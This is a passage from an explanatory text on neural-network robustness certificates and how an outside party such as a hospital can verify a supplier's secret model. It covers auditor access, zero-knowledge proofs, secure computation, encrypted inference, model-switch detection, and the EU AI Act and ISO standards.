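Cullen and colleagues argue that a certificate does not yet hold for the system that runs. Their main point is that a certificate can't show whether someone has already tampered with an input. It bounds the distance to the nearest input that the network labels differently, whether or not the current label is correct. In the two-input network, suppose the true input is (1, 0), whose correct label is A, and an attacker replaces it with (0, 0). The network outputs B, and a verifier can correctly certify that output at a radius of 0.2. Attacked inputs may tend to have smaller certificates because they often lie near a boundary, but Cullen and colleagues stress that no theorem guarantees this.

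They add that attackers don't have to keep to the chosen norm. An attacker can rotate a picture, or plant a hidden weakness during training, which a norm-ball certificate doesn't cover. They also worry that the word "guarantee" will make users complacent, so that certificates become "security theater" and displace other protections.

Partial protection is worth more than Cullen and colleagues allow. They accept that it is an improvement but think that misunderstanding will probably outweigh the benefit. Suppose an attacker can change a picture by at most ε, and the picture that arrives has a certificate of radius ε. The original picture lies within that radius, so the classifier would have given it the same label. The user doesn't need to know whether an attack took place, because it can't have changed the label. This guarantee doesn't apply in the example, where the attacker moved the input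 by 1, five times the certified radius. Cullen and colleagues grant that the label is safe if the attacker stays within the certified limit.

The disagreement therefore depends on whether anything enforces that limit. An attacker who can only add faint noise to a file might have to stay within it to avoid notice. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign does not have to, and a certificate for small changes to every pixel gives no protection against the sticker. Cullen and colleagues' concern about complacency is plausible, but its extent is unknown. They argue mainly by analogy with privacy guarantees that became advertising, and give no evidence that certificates have misled users in this way.

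They also recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model, since a published radius helps an attacker search. This would be awkward for the hospital in the earlier example, which needs to see the certificate because it can't inspect the model. The hospital also has to trust that the supplier runs the model that was certified.

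## How can an outsider check a model whose weights are secret?

The supplier in the hospital example can run a white-box verifier, but the hospital has no reason to trust the result the supplier reports. The hospital sees only the model's outputs, and queries alone cannot prove that an arbitrary classifier is robust.

The hospital needs to know that a particular set of weights passes the verifier and that the service uses those weights to answer. An independent auditor or a cryptographic proof can show that the weights pass, but showing that the service uses them takes a separate check.

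### Letting an auditor run the tools

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who can only send queries will miss problems. For example, a developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. These auditors also can't see the system's separate parts. If the supplier puts a filter in front of the classifier to reject suspicious scans, they can't tell whether the classifier is robust or the filter is stopping the attacks.

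Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box access", in which the auditor can run any program on the model but cannot copy the weights. The auditor could run a verifier such as α,β-CROWN this way and produce the same certificates as the supplier. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see code, documentation and deployment details. For a robustness certificate, those details should include the service's software and number format, because rounding can change the predicted label.

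Suppliers worry that audits will leak their models. To prevent this, Casper and colleagues propose restricted software interfaces, secure research sites and legal agreements like those in other audited industries. The interface has to limit what the auditor's programs can output, because an unrestricted program could print the weights. A verifier can work within tight limits because it only needs to output "certified" or "not certified", which carries at most one bit. A thousand such results carry at most 1,000 bits, whereas 2.9 million weights in 32-bit format take up about 93 million.

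The computation is practical for networks that verifiers can handle. A sample of 738 images is enough to estimate certified accuracy to within five percentage points. At 1,000 seconds per image, checking the sample takes at most about eight and a half days on one machine. Secure premises and legal agreements may cost more than the computation.

Some companies have opposed this kind of access. In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google's claim is reasonable for ordinary accuracy but wrong for worst-case robustness.

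Even with supervised access, the hospital depends on the auditor's honesty and competence. The auditor sees only the model that the supplier loads for the audit, which may not be the one that answers the hospital's queries.

### Proving a certificate without revealing the weights

Cryptography can remove the need for a trusted auditor. The supplier first publishes a commitment, a short string computed from the weights. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that the string must reveal nothing about the weights, and that the supplier must be unable to pass off different weights later as the committed ones. The supplier then gives a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the hospital that a statement about the committed weights is true without revealing anything else about them.

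Such proofs rely on random checks. Suppose the supplier has committed to three matrices and wants to prove that one is the product of the other two. The supplier encodes the matrices as polynomials and answers questions about their values at random points. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so a false claim would almost certainly fail the check. Random masks on the answers keep the matrices secret.

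Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, use this method in PANDA, a system that proves the results of CROWN, the bound-propagation method. For the two-input network at (1, 0) with ε = 0.6, the steps would be as follows:

1. The hospital and the supplier agree on the input, ε, the architecture and the claim that the margin cannot fall below zero.
2. The supplier runs CROWN privately, using whole numbers in place of decimals. It commits to the weights and to every intermediate result, such as the range from −0.2 to 2.2 for each ReLU's argument.
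3. The supplier proves that each matrix calculation is correct, that each straight line really bounds its ReLU, and that the final bound supports the claim.
4. The hospital checks the proof against the commitments. It learns that the claim holds, but not that the lower bound is 0.3.

PANDA saves work by proving only that CROWN's choices are valid, without proving how CROWN made them. For example, the lower line for a ReLU can have slope 0 or 1. The supplier proves that the secret slope a satisfies a(a − 1) = 0, which is true only for those two values.

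Smooth activation functions such as tanh need a different check, because a line must stay on one side of a curve across a whole range. The gap between the line and the curve can be smallest only at an end of the range or where the two have the same slope. An S-shaped curve like tanh has any given slope at no more than two points, so it is enough to check those points and the two ends of the range, four points at most.

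The table shows average times on MNIST networks, with one processor core per proof.

| Layers | Neurons per hidden layer | Activation | CROWN alone | Making the proof | Checking the proof | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | ReLU | 0.00013 s | 23 s | 1.0 s | 3 MB |
| 3 | 1,024 | ReLU | 0.22 s | 102 s | 4.6 s | 9 MB |
| 4 | 1,024 | ReLU | 0.44 s | 226 s | 9.6 s | 17 MB |
| 4 | 1,024 | tanh | 0.46 s | 334 s | 14.3 s | 32 MB |

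The four-layer networks have 2.9 million parameters. Checking a proof takes more than 20 times as long as running CROWN with the weights, so the proof keeps the supplier's weights secret without reducing the hospital's computation. If every proof took 226 seconds, proving results for 738 images would take about 46 hours on one core.

The hospital should choose those images after the supplier has committed to its weights. Luck and colleagues show that a supplier who knows the audit data in advance can produce a model that passes the audit but performs badly on new data from the same source.

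PANDA's guarantee has some gaps. The program that Zhong and colleagues timed leaves out the steps that make the proofs zero-knowledge, though they expect these steps to add only a small constant factor to the proving time. The architecture is public, although a supplier could disguise it with dummy layers. The proof covers a calculation in rounded numbers, and Zhong and colleagues have not proved that the result holds for the original network. They tested PANDA only on images that CROWN had already certified. It confirmed every certificate, but these tests could not show whether rounding ever produces a false one. They say another 2026 system, Azkaban, provably accounts for rounding, but report that its proofs are larger and take longer to make.

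PANDA can prove only what CROWN can. An auditor with supervised access can also use branch and bound, and so certify images that PANDA cannot.

Related systems prove that a model is fair. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) certifies individual fairness, which requires a model to treat similar people similarly. According to Zhong and colleagues, it can handle only models with about 100 parameters, because its proving time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. *FairZK* (2025) reports producing a proof in 343 seconds for a model with 47 million parameters. It bounds fairness using the weights and summary information about the inputs, without examining individual cases.

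One component of *FairZK* proves a bound on a matrix's spectral norm. This could be useful for robustness, because L2 Lipschitz certificates need that operator norm for each layer. A supplier could perhaps prove a Lipschitz constant once and reuse it for every image, so the hospital would no longer have to take the constant on trust.

### Hiding the image as well

PANDA requires the hospital to show the supplier each image, which may be unacceptable for patients' scans. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) keeps both the image and the weights secret. In its system, SecureCROWN, each side splits every secret number it holds into two random-looking parts that add up to that number, then keeps one part and sends the other to the other side. The two sides then run CROWN together on these parts. Each side can add numbers alone, but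 to multiply them, the two must exchange masked values, using random numbers from a third party called a dealer.

Neither side can see whether a ReLU is active, so SecureCROWN replaces the usual choice between cases with a formula. If a ReLU's argument ranges from l to u, the slope of its bounding lines is

ReLU(u) / (ReLU(u) + ReLU(−l)),

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For the two-input network at (1, 0) with ε = 0.6, this gives 2.2/2.4, or about 0.917. The lower bound on the margin is then 0.8 × 0.917 − 0.5, or about 0.23. The hospital would learn this number, and the supplier would learn nothing about the input.

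The largest network Song and colleagues tested had ten layers of 200 neurons and classified CIFAR-10 images. A check took up to 200 seconds and 604 MB of communication, after the dealer had prepared 31 GB of random data. Each check covers one rival class, so a full certificate for ten classes takes nine checks. At a radius of 0.001, about a quarter of a brightness step, SecureCROWN certified 28 of 52 images. It made the same decisions as ordinary CROWN in every test.

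SecureCROWN protects secrets, but a dishonest supplier could still enter the weights of a more robust network than the one it sells. Song and colleagues assume that both sides follow the protocol and that the dealer colludes with neither.

Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data, can also keep images secret. *Private and Reliable Neural Network Inference* (Jovanović, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) combines it with randomized smoothing in a system called Phoenix. The hospital would send one encrypted scan. The supplier's server would add noise to copies of it, classify them, count the votes and run the statistical test without decrypting anything. The hospital would decrypt the result, which is either a label with a guarantee or an abstention. Phoenix took about 15 minutes per image for MNIST and 110 minutes for CIFAR.

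The encryption supports addition and multiplication but not comparison, so Phoenix uses polynomials to approximate the step that finds the highest score. The approximation is reliable only if the scores stay within certain limits, which the server can't check because they are encrypted. Jovanović and colleagues therefore estimate from a sample how often the scores break these limits and add that probability to the smoothing error. In *Reliability Guarantees on Private Data* (2022), Jovanović puts the total error probability at around 1%. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) shows that encrypted networks can also fail when values overflow, and presents a design that provably prevents this for every permitted input.

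Phoenix also assumes that the server follows the protocol. It leaves the vote to the server partly because a client might invalidate the guarantee by choosing unsuitable settings. The hospital therefore has to trust the server's count. It could count the votes itself by sending noisy scans through the ordinary query interface, but then the supplier would see the scans.

### Checking which model is running

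After a successful audit, a supplier could replace the certified model with a smaller one that needs less computation. A published hash, a short fingerprint of the model file, would not reveal this, because the supplier could publish the hash of the certified file while running the smaller model.

A commitment to the weights can prevent such a switch. Luck and colleagues describe a procedure in which the supplier sends a zero-knowledge proof with every answer, showing that the committed model produced that answer from the user's input. They add that the auditor can sign the commitment. An auditor with supervised access could therefore certify the model with the best available verifier and sign a commitment to its weights, and the supplier could then prove that each answer came from those weights. However, every answer would need its own proof, and such proofs take a lot of computation. *Zero-Knowledge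 AI Inference with High Precision* (2025) attributes this to the nonlinear steps in a network and notes that the proofs also lose numerical precision.

Test queries need much less computation but give weaker evidence. *PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) assumes a trusted server that holds a copy of the original model. The server alters training images so that they lie close to the decision boundary and records the original model's labels. A user sends a few of these images to the service, and a different label shows that the model has changed.

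A small change to a model is most likely to alter the labels of inputs near the decision boundary. Suppose the supplier of the two-input network raises class B's fixed score from 0.5 to 0.55. The label at (1, 0) is still A, but the safe radius there falls from 0.75 to 0.725, so a certificate for 0.74 is no longer valid. A query at (0.26, 0) reveals the change, because A's score there is 0.52, which is now below B's, and the label switches from A to B.

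A dishonest supplier might try to recognize the test pictures and answer them with the original model. PublicCheck therefore makes the test pictures look like ordinary inputs and gives each user new ones. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, fewer than ten queries were enough to detect every modified model, including compressed models and models with hidden backdoors. Passing the test does not prove that a model is unmodified, because a supplier could limit the change in the network's behavior to a region that the test pictures miss. The test can also raise a false alarm if a picture lies so close to the decision boundary that ordinary rounding differences change its label.

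| Method | What the outsider learns | What the supplier learns about the images | What the outsider has to trust | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised access | The auditor's results | Possibly everything, since its machines run the tests | The auditor, and that the supplier loaded the right model | Any certificate a white-box verifier can produce |
| PANDA | The architecture and whether the claim holds | Everything | The cryptography and the effect of rounding | A CROWN certificate for the committed weights |
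| SecureCROWN | The architecture and a lower bound on the margin | Nothing | The supplier and the dealer | A CROWN certificate for the weights the supplier enters |
| Phoenix | A label with its guarantee, or an abstention | Nothing | The supplier | A smoothing certificate with a small error probability |
| Proof with every answer | The answer and whether the committed model produced it | Everything | The cryptography | That the committed model is running, but not that it is robust |
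| PublicCheck | Whether the test labels match | The test pictures | The server that creates the pictures | Evidence that the model has not changed |

### What laws and standards require

Casper and colleagues observed in 2024 that calls for AI audits often leave open how much access auditors should have. The EU AI Act, adopted that year, is more specific about access than about evidence. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of robustness and, where appropriate, to include measures against adversarial examples. The article doesn't specify a perturbation set, a radius or a minimum certified accuracy, so suppliers don't have to produce the kind of certificate that verifiers issue.

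Suppliers of many high-risk systems can assess their own compliance. Where the Act requires an outside assessor, called a notified body, Annex VII gives the assessor access to the trained model and its parameters only on a reasoned request, after other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient. If the supplier claims worst-case robustness, the assessor could cite the limits of black-box certification to support such a request. But the supplier might respond that a zero-knowledge proof is another reasonable means of checking, so the assessor doesn't need the weights.

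The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, sets out how to assess the robustness of neural networks with formal methods, the mathematical techniques that include the white-box verifiers. The standard is voluntary, so the hospital would have to write it into its contract, along with any right to have an auditor examine the model.
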